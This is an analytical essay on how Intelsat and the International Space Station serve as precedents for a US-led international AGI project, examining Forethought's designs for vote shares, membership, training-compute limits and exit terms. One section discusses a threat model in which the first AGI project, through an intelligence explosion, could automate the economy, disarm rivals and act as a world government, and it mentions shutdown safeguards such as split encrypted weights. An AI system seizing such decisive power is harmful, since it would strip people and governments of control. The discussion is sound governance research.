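The interim agreement described a single global system as the aim, but no article forbade members to build another. Under the definitive agreement, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would consider whether the new system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The Assembly could only make recommendations, though the United States could give them some force by refusing to launch a satellite that the Assembly had not supported.

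Countries began to launch satellites for domestic use in the 1970s, starting with Canada in 1972, and regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab countries' Arabsat followed in the 1980s. The United States ceased to be the only Western supplier of launches when Ariane began flying in 1979. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat strategist, also describes how deregulation in the 1980s opened the market. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988, and during the 1990s Intelsat lost ordinary point-to-point telephone calls to cables.

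Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, even though a busy route between rich countries was much more profitable than a quiet one. This rule helped attract poorer members, but it made Intelsat vulnerable once it lost its monopoly. A competitor could serve only the busy routes and undercut it. If Intelsat responded by cutting prices on those routes, it also had to cut them in developing countries, where it had few rivals and could otherwise have charged much more.

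The United States also had less reason to protect Intelsat after the Cold War. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to a separate company, New Skies, and in 2000 Congress passed a law pressing for privatisation. The Soviet-led rival never did Intelsat much damage. The pressure on its monopoly came from allies that built their own systems and American companies that wanted part of the market, and the United States eventually stopped defending it.

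### Intelsat as a precedent for AGI

Forethought's 2025 report calls Intelsat "proof of concept" that several governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology, with benefits for both the leading state and its allies. The report does not try to show that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, or that governments should jointly build AGI, which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. Forethought has since used Intelsat as the basis for a full design of a US-led project in which allies have votes.

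The history supports a modest version of the claim. The United States was well ahead and faced little foreign pressure to share, but still accepted rules that gave allies some influence. Weighted voting let it do so without giving up its majority. Intelsat also built a working global system, though it missed its late-1967 target for global coverage by more than a year. The evidence that Intelsat increased American influence is much weaker. Forethought cites the many developing countries that joined and the worldwide reach of American media, but American films and television would probably have spread anyway.

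The more serious problem is that the United States kept the most sensitive technology to itself. It did not share its rockets, which were closely related to nuclear missiles, and its armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications. In early 1964 the United States proposed a system to serve both commercial customers and the American military. Chayes reports that European officials called this a "political non-starter", and that Sweden and Austria said they could not join a system half reserved for American military needs. Intelsat could leave out military communications because armed forces could build their own satellites. This separation would be much harder for an AI project, since the same model weights can serve a company and an army.

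Forethought accepts that AGI will matter more to the military than communications satellites did, and suggests a small membership. One option is the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Another is to give a few founding members full access to the technology and everyone else less. Forethought also concedes that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which conflicts somewhat with both options. The Dutch company ASML makes essential machines for producing chips, and TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan belongs to the Five Eyes, and a government that controls an essential supplier could reasonably refuse second-class membership.

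The partners' leverage also differs. Intelsat needed other countries as customers with ground stations for as long as it operated, whereas a leading AI state mainly needs them as suppliers, and might need them less once it owned enough chips or could make its own. Allies would therefore be wise to secure their votes before delivering the equipment. Forethought expects Washington's current dependence on allies to make an agreement more attractive to Washington but slower to negotiate, because the allies can hold out for better terms.

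The third difference is private ownership. In the 1960s the US government paid for much of the satellite research and controlled every American rocket, so even AT&T could not have built its satellite network without government help. COMSAT was also a new company, with no established business for the government to take over. AI companies already own or rent the chips, hold the weights and have investors to satisfy. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to security, but it leaves open whether they will do so in time. In 1962 Congress created a new company and let the existing firms buy half the shares, which may be a more useful precedent for AI than anything in the international agreement.

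The two-stage method carries a risk for AI that the satellite case did not show. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States could trade later influence for early control. Forethought recognises that a country expecting its AI lead to grow may be less willing to make that trade. Its partners should be more cautious too. The Europeans waited almost nine years for the definitive terms, and mostly lost contracts and influence over a telephone service. If AGI arrived during such a wait, the leading state might make all the important decisions before its partners received their larger votes. The partners could ask for an interim agreement that expires on a fixed date, or for voting shares that change automatically if negotiations overrun.

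## The International Space Station: a national programme opened to partners

The International Space Station is a laboratory about 400 km above the Earth, where crews have lived continuously since November 2000. It began as an American programme. The United States invited its allies to join in 1984 and Russia in 1993. By 1993, NASA, the American space agency, had received about $10 billion for the station but had not launched any part of it. The station is the closest precedent for a leading state opening its own programme to partners after years of work.

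### An invitation settled in a week

President Reagan announced the station on 25 January 1984, told NASA to build it within a decade, and invited other countries to take part. Logsdon (1998), in *Together in Orbit*, shows that the invitation was a late addition. Pentagon officials worried about losing technology, and in 1982 their objections held up the export licences that American companies needed to discuss the station with foreign ones. Supporters of cooperation at NASA then kept quiet about the idea for fear of losing the whole project. The model they showed Reagan in December 1983 had no foreign parts. On 18 January, a week before the speech, a few senior officials decided to invite the allies, without any formal assessment of the risks.

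The allies had some reason to be wary. In the early 1970s Europe spent about $20 million studying what it could build for the Space Shuttle, and came to prefer a "tug" for moving satellites between orbits. NASA then rejected the tug, and also decided that no critical part of the Shuttle should come from abroad. Europe built a laboratory for the Shuttle's cargo bay instead, and many Europeans thought they had made a poor bargain.

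The partners joined the station anyway. Japan wanted to learn advanced techniques such as assembling large structures in space, and both Japan and Europe hoped eventually to operate independently in space. Canadian officials had ranked the station last among three possible projects, but politicians noticed how popular the Shuttle and its astronauts were. After talks that had nearly failed more than once, the United States, Canada and several European countries signed an agreement in September 1988 on the station, which Reagan had named Freedom. Japan signed later.

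### One vote in the House

Freedom's costs rose and NASA kept redesigning it. In March 1993 President Clinton ordered another redesign and told NASA to consider using Russian equipment. That June the House of Representatives approved the station's funding by 216 votes to 215. A year later, with Russia as a partner, the margin was more than 100. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, credit Russia's entry with the increase in support. Russia's entry probably helped a good deal, though the House was also voting on a redesigned station with a capped annual budget. Foreign partners can evidently protect a national project from being cancelled by its own legislature, and an AI project may need that protection if it lasts many years and several presidencies.

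In December 1993, the four existing partners (the United States, Canada, Japan and the European governments acting together) formally invited Russia to join. The American government had three main reasons.

The first was capability. Russia had years of experience with its own station, Mir, and could provide a propulsion module, Soyuz capsules to serve as lifeboats, and a second way of reaching the ISS. NASA expected Russian participation to raise the crew from four to six and bring completion forward by 15 months.

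The second reason was to save money, and it was a bad one. NASA estimated that the new plan would save $2 billion, but $1.6 billion of this came from finishing early, which removed 15 months of running costs from the total. GAO's *Space Station* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that Russian participation would save the station programme $0.5 billion but cost it $0.9 billion. It would also add about $1.4 billion in costs elsewhere in NASA's budget. More than half of that was for two extra Shuttle flights, which the auditors priced at the average cost of $373 million each. NASA preferred to count only the extra fuel and supplies, about $40 million a flight. This would reduce the added cost by about $670 million but still leave no saving.

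Part of the cost came from moving the station to an orbit that Russian rockets could reach. Russia launches from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which is much further north than Florida, and a rocket needs extra fuel to reach an orbit whose tilt from the equator is smaller than its launch site's latitude. NASA therefore raised the planned tilt from 28.8 to 51.6 degrees. This reduced the Shuttle's capacity by about six tonnes per flight, and GAO expected NASA to spend at least $185 million to recover it.

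The third reason was to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills. Orders from the Russian state had collapsed, and the country's space and missile firms had made deals with Iraq, Iran and India. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) that NASA was buying nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services over four years. NASA hoped the orders would keep engineers employed and encourage Russia to obey international limits on missile exports.

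The orders seem to have worked in part. Specialists at a workshop that Logsdon and Millar organised in December 2000 thought that Western business had kept missile experts from emigrating and had turned leading firms towards civilian products, though they gave more of the credit to commercial contracts than to the station. Congress was not fully reassured, and in 2000 it passed a law that stopped most new NASA payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran build missiles. The United States had hoped the station would give it influence over Russia, but in 2005 Congress had to make an exception to the law because NASA would soon need seats on Soyuz to keep the station running.

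### What the earlier partners lost and gained

Europe, Japan and Canada had to renegotiate an agreement they had signed only five years earlier. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the decision to bring in Russia caused "considerable strain", adding to irritation over American redesigns. The new agreement also placed them below Russia, describing American and Russian modules as the station's foundation and saying that European and Japanese ones "significantly enhance" it.

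They also became dependent on Russian budgets. The Office had warned against putting Russia on the "critical path", the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) reported that a funding shortage had delayed Russia's service module, which was to provide early living quarters and engines. NASA was making plans in case Russia also failed to supply the cargo ships that raise the station's orbit. The service module arrived in July 2000, more than two years late.

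The benefit of including Russia became clear in 2003, when the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth. NASA grounded the remaining Shuttles for two and a half years, and only Russia's Soyuz could carry crews. Without Russia, the partners would probably have had to leave the station empty. They had little choice about accepting less influence in exchange for a more reliable station, but the trade seems reasonable.

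### The 1998 agreement

Fifteen governments signed a new agreement in January 1998, which Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces in full. The agreement gives the United States the "lead role" in management and coordination. NASA is responsible for fitting the parts together, setting overall safety rules and planning operations. The management boards aim for consensus. If they can't reach it, NASA's chair generally decides, under separate memoranda between NASA and each partner's agency, such as the *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with ESA. This gave the United States the final say without the weighted votes it had needed in Intelsat, but each partner can decide design questions that concern only its own module.

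Each partner owns the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens anywhere on board. For patent purposes, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. No partner had to hand its property to an international body, which makes this a much milder form of conversion than the Atomic Development Authority or even Urenco.

A partner earns the right to use the station by contributing to it. Those that supply laboratories keep part of the space in them, and those that supply power, transport or other services get a fixed share of the laboratories in return. The memoranda set the percentages:

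| Laboratory | Provider's share (%) | NASA's share (%) | Canada's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destiny (United States) | 97.7 | as provider | 2.3 |
| Columbus (Europe) | 51 | 46.7 | 2.3 |
| Kibo (Japan) | 51 | 46.7 | 2.3 |
| Russian modules | 100 | 0 | 0 |

NASA gets nearly half the use of two laboratories it did not build because it supplies their electricity. Outside the Russian modules, it also has 76.6% of shared resources such as power and crew time, while Japan has 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. In an AI project, a country that supplied data centres could earn a fixed share of the computing time, since such a share is easier to measure than influence over policy.

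Partners can barter or sell their shares, and under the agreement they should keep cash payments to a minimum. Europe, for example, built two connecting modules for NASA, which in return launched Columbus on the Shuttle. Europe later covered its share of the running costs with cargo flights. Like ITER's contributions in kind, barter lets governments spend the money at home. It also avoids arguments about exchange rates, though the partners still have to agree on the relative value of what they exchange.

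The governments waive almost all claims against one another and one another's contractors for damage caused by station work. If a Russian cargo ship hits an American module, the United States pays for its own repairs. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, disputes over intellectual property, or injured people's own claims. It also leaves the partners liable to outsiders. A similar waiver would help AI partners whose chips or software damaged one another's equipment. It would do less about the accidents people worry about most, because the victims would mainly be outside the project.

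The rules on technical data distinguish the information partners need to connect their parts of the station from the information they would need to copy each other's parts. Partners normally share information about connections and safety freely. A partner can mark detailed designs and manufacturing data so that the recipient may use them only for the station and may not pass them on, and these duties continue after a partner leaves. National export laws override the duty to share, and partners exchange classified data only if both sides agree. Similarly, an AI project could publish the specifications for connecting to a model while keeping its weights secret.

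Two other clauses would matter more for AI than they have for the station. The partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful, so a leading state with the same right could approve its own military work. Governments also promise only their "best efforts" to obtain funding from their legislatures, and any of them can leave with a year's notice.

If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can still operate the Canadian equipment, mainly robotic arms, and must hand over drawings, software and spare parts, for which the United States must compensate it. Russia provides the engines that keep the station in orbit, but it only has to try to negotiate terms before leaving. It presumably had the bargaining power to refuse the conditions that Canada accepted. The other partners were left relying on Russia's own need for the station to keep it in the programme.

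### The partnership after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested that need. Most of the station's electricity comes from American solar panels, which also supply the Russian side. American gyroscopes usually keep the station pointing the right way, and Russian thrusters help when the gyroscopes reach their limits. Russian engines and cargo ships provide most of the pushes that stop the station from sinking into the atmosphere. Neither side could simply detach its half and keep operating it.

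On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on social media who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall if the West ended cooperation. The following month an American astronaut returned to Earth in a Soyuz as planned. In July Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave "after 2024", but that same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to swap seats, so that an American flies on each Soyuz and a Russian on each American crew ship. If either type of ship is grounded, both countries still have someone on the station who can run their equipment. In 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

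Other joint space projects ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia withdrew its staff from Europe's launch site in French Guiana, and ESA dropped Russia from a Mars rover mission that was months from launch. The station continued despite the same war and sanctions, which is fairly good evidence that the partners' dependence on each other kept it together. It isn't proof, because the station was also the only place Russia could send its cosmonauts, and leaving would have embarrassed a country proud of its history in space.

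The station partners' dependence on each other did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014, when Soyuz was NASA's only way of getting astronauts to the station, or from launching a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An AI project whose members depended on each other might likewise survive a war between them or their allies without helping to prevent it.

The United States has also worked to reduce its dependence on Russia. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA bought seats on Soyuz for up to about $90 million each. It paid American companies to develop replacements, and SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. American cargo ships have since raised the station's orbit too, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle to bring the station down. Russia is still hard to replace, but much less so than in 2014.

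### Plans for retirement

In July 2026 Russia and the United States agreed to operate the station through 2030 and then wind it down, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). They signed nothing, the Russian television channel Zvezda reported in *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026). In August NASA's station manager said the agency also wants to extend the seat swaps by 12 to 18 months, according to Revtov's *NASA и «Роскосмос» могут продлить соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

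On 8 December the House and Senate committees responsible for NASA agreed on a bill that would extend the station's operations through 2032 (Senate Commerce Committee, *NASA Authorization Act of 2026 Ensures U.S. Will Remain Global Leader*, 2026). Neither chamber has yet passed the agreed text. The chairman of the House committee has urged Congress to send it to the president before the end of the year (Cowing, *House/Senate Agree On NASA Authorization Act of 2026*, 2026). If it becomes law and Russia still ends its participation in 2030, NASA will have to find another way to keep the station in orbit for two years.

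The station may not last that long. *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (Turner, 2026) describes a June scare over escaping air, and The Moscow Times reports that the leaks have strained relations between the two agencies. NASA does not plan to build another government station in low orbit. Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026) reports that in October the agency asked companies to propose commercial ones. NASA's current partners could then become customers, with no modules of their own and no seat on a management board.

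### China's exclusion

China has never been a partner. All the partner governments must agree in writing to amend the 1998 agreement, so any one of them can keep a newcomer out. Even an experiment by an outside country needs every partner's consent. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to take part, but American politicians feared that China would use the station to acquire missile technology, and many objected to its human rights record.

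In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law specifically authorises it. Congress has renewed the rule in its annual spending laws and added a narrow exception, which applies if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involves no officials with a direct part in human rights abuses. The rule does not cover multilateral meetings, but it would make it very hard to run a partnership in which NASA had to exchange designs with Chinese engineers.

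China built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews on it almost continuously since 2021. It is much smaller than the International Space Station and normally has a crew of three. China adopted the goal of a station in 1992 and approved the current project in 2010, so the American law can't have caused it. Exclusion may have made the project more urgent, and it left American engineers knowing less about how the Chinese work. China now offers places for other countries' experiments and has agreed to train Pakistani astronauts. If the American commercial stations are late, Tiangong could be the only crewed station in orbit for a time.

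The United States invited Russia to join the station when Russia was poor, had skills that Washington did not want sold to other countries, and would accept American leadership. It excluded China, which had money and a growing programme of its own. China's position in AI today is much more like its position in space in 2011 than like Russia's in 1993. A US-led AI project that followed this precedent would probably leave out China, whose programme worries Washington most.

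### Which parts of an AI project could hold partners together

The station shows that partners are less likely to leave when each supplies something that the others need every day and can't quickly replace. Much of what goes into an AI project doesn't meet at least one of these conditions.

| What a partner supplies | How soon the others could replace it | What happens if the partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
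| Model weights | At once, if they have a copy | Everyone with a copy and chips keeps the current model |
| Training methods and data | Quickly, if their own staff have worked with them | The others can start the next training run |
| Chips in its data centres | Months or longer, depending on supply | Training and use slow down |
| Electricity and sites | Often years for large sites | The chips there stop, but those elsewhere keep running |
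| Chip-making machines and their upkeep | Probably many years | Existing chips keep working, but new ones become scarce |

Dividing the data centres among countries would create a weaker bond than dividing a space station. Suppose two countries each host half of the chips for a training run that takes 100 days. If one leaves, the other can finish in roughly 200 days, provided it has a copy of the unfinished model. That would be a serious delay in a race, but a space station that loses its engines eventually falls out of orbit. The bond would be stronger if the chips were locked so that neither country could use the model's weights alone.

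Chip-making, which relies on ASML and TSMC, is the most promising source of lasting dependence. A state that left the project could run its existing chips for years, but without new ones it would gradually fall behind projects that could get them. The threat of being cut off would therefore be more useful against a state that expects the competition to last than against one that thinks its next model will be decisive.

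Partners should also expect the leading state to look for substitutes, as NASA did when it paid for alternatives to Soyuz. The United States already subsidises chip factories at home, which gives suppliers another reason to settle their rights early. Canada's exit clause suggests that a country supplying something essential may have to promise its designs and spare parts to the leading state if it leaves, and may get no such promise in return.

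## "Intelsat for AGI": a US-led project with allied votes

In January 2026 Forethought published William MacAskill's design for an organisation similar to Intelsat that would build AGI. MacAskill had also co-written Forethought's history of Intelsat. Under his design, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and make most decisions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving allies real influence over only a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project, while making the project quicker to run and easier for Washington to accept.

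The design appears in a working note, and MacAskill does not currently plan to continue the research. He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but expects to be wrong about many of the details. He has become more hesitant since he first drafted the note, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the main safety problems. He published a detailed plan anyway because some event might suddenly change political opinion, and leaders might then set up a project in a hurry.

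### Members and their obligations

The nine founding members would be the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and four that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy shares and join later, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. Although Taiwan is important to chip-making, he leaves it out of the founders to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could still buy in as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

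Companies could also buy shares, which would give them profits but no votes. The project would hire one or more of these companies to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead that it could slow down when the work became dangerous. MacAskill writes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum from its paying shareholders, the United States would owe most of it, about $578 billion. The other eight founders would owe $167 billion between them, and later buyers $256 billion.

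Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the organisation approved. That threshold is about twice what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. A member would also have to accept oversight to check that it was not giving the model the ability to automate AI research. The organisation could change the threshold as methods improved.

A country could stay outside the project and still be "in good standing" if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. MacAskill sets aside 10% of the equity for these countries, half divided equally and half by population. A country that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

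The treaty would be an interim agreement, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If the project built AGI in 2030, the interim terms could last until 2035, and the most important decisions might well come in those five years. Intelsat's definitive terms were three years late, and MacAskill includes no fallback in case these are late too.

### Counting the votes

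Votes follow equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders have 15% between them, countries in good standing have 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale in stages. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds, which leaves it short by:

66.7 − 52 = 14.7

The United States needs another 14.7 points to pass a decision. It can get them from the other founders, who hold 15, if practically all of them agree, or from the buyers and the countries in good standing, which together hold 33. The other founders cannot block a decision by voting against it, because everyone else holds 85% of the vote.

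Their power to block major decisions comes from an additional rule that at least two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must also agree, with each counted equally. Any four founders can therefore block a decision, for example the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, or Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits this rule. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amendments to the treaty. The United States could therefore rewrite the allies' rights with the support of any members holding another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants meaningful limits on American power in the most important decisions, but those limits depend mainly on the missing rule.

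The allies could be weaker still, depending on how non-voting shares are counted. MacAskill does not say whether shares owned by companies would be excluded from the total. If they were, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points. If only issued shares counted, it would also have that share at the start, before anyone had bought in. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these countries would not be members. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and even India's portion would be only about 1%.

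| Shares that count | US votes (%) | Further votes needed for two thirds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 57.8 | 8.9 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5 | None |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6 | None |

The drafters could instead calculate the two-thirds threshold from all 100 points, including any that no one can cast. But if only the founders had votes, the United States would need 14.7 of its allies' 15 points, so almost every ally would have a veto. Restoring the founders' rule would be simpler.

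Allies would vote on a list of major decisions, including which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to enforce the treaty. They would also vote on limits to the principles that guide the AI's behaviour, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person. The United States could decide the budget and the size and starting date of a training run alone, within a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes. This would give it more freedom than it had in Intelsat, where it needed allied votes for budgets and launches. The gap is worrying because a developer can use a model internally to build the next one long before anyone votes on releasing it.

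### Three alternatives to an international project

MacAskill compares his preferred coalition of democracies with three other ways of developing AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits formally; possibly a longer lead | More bureaucracy; more people who could leak secrets |
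| Regulated private companies | Less racing, so more time for safety; possibly better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| UN project | Easier to achieve; authoritarian states win fewer concessions; less exposed to a Security Council deadlock | Less legitimate; China would probably stay out, which raises the risk of a race or a conflict |

He concludes that an international project is the most desirable feasible option. His main hesitations are the risk of poor decision-making, the novelty of the arrangement and the concentration of power compared with well-regulated companies. The comparison with companies is the one governments would face, since companies hold frontier AI today. The case for converting a national project is much easier to make once a government has taken control of AI development.

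### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give a more dramatic reason for involving several countries, which is that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. If developers learn how to make AGI reliably follow a set of principles, the project's board would probably choose those principles and have the final word on what they mean. If AI also takes over AI research and improves extremely fast (an "intelligence explosion"), the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other armies and stop anyone else from catching up.

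They think this possibility, which they do not treat as certain, makes a coalition of democracies more attractive. A simple calculation illustrates the point. If there is a 20% chance that a democratic country's leader has authoritarian ambitions, a project under one leader carries a 20% risk. If four leaders would all have to conspire, the risk falls to:

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%

This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, which seems optimistic because authoritarian movements spread across borders and a powerful president can pressure weaker allies. The result also depends on how many leaders have to agree. In MacAskill's design, one leader is enough for ordinary decisions, and major decisions need six only if the treaty includes the founders' rule.

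MacAskill and Hadshar prefer democracies to a global body partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. The first step is larger in orders of magnitude, but the second adds most of the people alive. The nine founding countries contain less than a tenth of the world's population, and MacAskill concedes that his membership list is unjust to everyone else. He defends it as possibly the only form of international control that Washington would accept.

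Each country's votes would be fixed in advance, because if they followed population, a country could multiply its citizens after AGI, such as by creating digital ones, and outvote the others. One reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, replied that a faction could do the same within a democracy and so gain control of that country's votes. Another reader wanted to spread training across many small computers. This reader doubted that elected officials would use AGI for everyone's benefit, since no democracy has ever offered its leaders so much power so quickly. That worry applies even more strongly to a purely American project, because allied votes would give other governments a way to object. But those votes would not protect Americans from abuses that the allies were willing to tolerate.

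### One Western project or several

MacAskill's design would stop members from training the most capable models outside the joint project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by two of his colleagues, concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. The paper compares one project with several and does not consider allied votes in detail.

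A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it somewhat. Competition sometimes improves safety, since rivals examine each other's products and want to look responsible. The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips might give the West a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop when continuing became dangerous.

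The effect on security is also mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it might even have more people and buildings to secure than the separate projects would have had.

They are persuaded by the effect on power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, the public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, and the project would grow closer to the US government. A treaty could require checks and balances, but they ask what would make a very powerful project comply. MacAskill proposes giving each founder part of the encrypted weights and a means of shutting down the data centres. This meets a good part of the objection if those safeguards work, but otherwise the allies' votes offer little more protection than Roosevelt's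 promises to Churchill.

Forethought also disputes an argument that supporters of a merger sometimes make, that one project will win anyway, so governments may as well design it carefully. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both break even. Regulators could keep a leader from pulling away by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best one. Governments can also get involved through contracts, without merging the projects.

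Adam Thierer objects more broadly to government control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of safety and similar aims. MacAskill's plan partly answers this objection because it would leave development to contractors and let companies own shares. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the US government to intervene if a private company comes close to AGI, and fear that it would act hastily and without its allies. That is a good reason to prepare a plan, but a weak reason to adopt it before the government has decided to intervene.

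### Restricting only the most dangerous training

A monopoly on all large training runs would also stop companies from building useful models. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower one. "Differential development" means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that the helpful ones come before the dangerous ones. Under this approach the international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that meet both of these conditions:

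- they exceed a set amount of compute;
- they aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

The focus on AI research follows from the idea of an intelligence explosion. If AI can improve AI without people, governments may have very little time to respond to anything else it makes possible, and a small lead could become a decisive one. A large model for cancer screening poses no such danger. MacAskill would also subsidise AI that helps governments cope, for example by forecasting events, analysing policies or finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for it with grants and prizes, or promise to buy it once it passed a test.

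A government could require a permit for every large training run, or ban only the training of large models that automate AI research. Permits would be more restrictive but less risky. MacAskill thinks either would be enforceable, because only a handful of companies can afford such training and inspectors could work inside them. The companies could still earn large profits from permitted models, so they would have less reason to cheat. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they could buy most of what advanced AI offers.

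One reader asked how to draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. MacAskill had partly anticipated this by comparing the rule to the law on fraud, which courts enforce even though no statute describes every fraud. The comparison works for a company that sets out to break the rule, but it helps less with ordinary programming models, because writing commercial software takes many of the same skills as running AI experiments. A company could cross the line unintentionally, and a strict regulator might have to ban some of the industry's most useful products. MacAskill also admits that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with a little extra training.

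His draft treaty tries to take this narrower approach by letting members train above 10²⁷ operations if they get approval and accept checks on automated research. But his summary of the plan says members would ban all frontier training outside the project. Companies would care a great deal which version governments adopted.

### What might bring Washington and its allies together

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to accept allied votes. Its partners could share the cost, send researchers, give the project priority for chips, and agree not to supply countries that break the training limit. Some foreign researchers might refuse to work on AGI that would leave America wholly dominant, and some American researchers might be reluctant to join a project run by their own government alone.

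He also lists threats that allies could make. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or allies could sell to China, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival of their own on the model of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. They could even threaten cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. He accepts that much of this seems unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, since Washington would give up so little. But allies also have less reason to risk a serious quarrel over votes on a few decisions.

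Events in 2026 made it clearer why allies want a formal say. US export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, took effect on 12 June, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company responded by withdrawing both worldwide. They were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models best at hacking. In September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

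American companies have called for a looser coalition. At a G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed that the United States lead an alliance on AI rules. Canada agreed, but the leaders made no binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the alliance to cover access to frontier models and a trade framework for chips that excludes China (ICT Business, *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*). In September OpenAI asked Washington to lead an effort on common standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use "Super Intelligence" for science and widen researchers' access to computing (IANS, 2026, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*). Governments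 have not yet begun to share control, though cooperating on access, trade and standards may make it easier to negotiate about control later.

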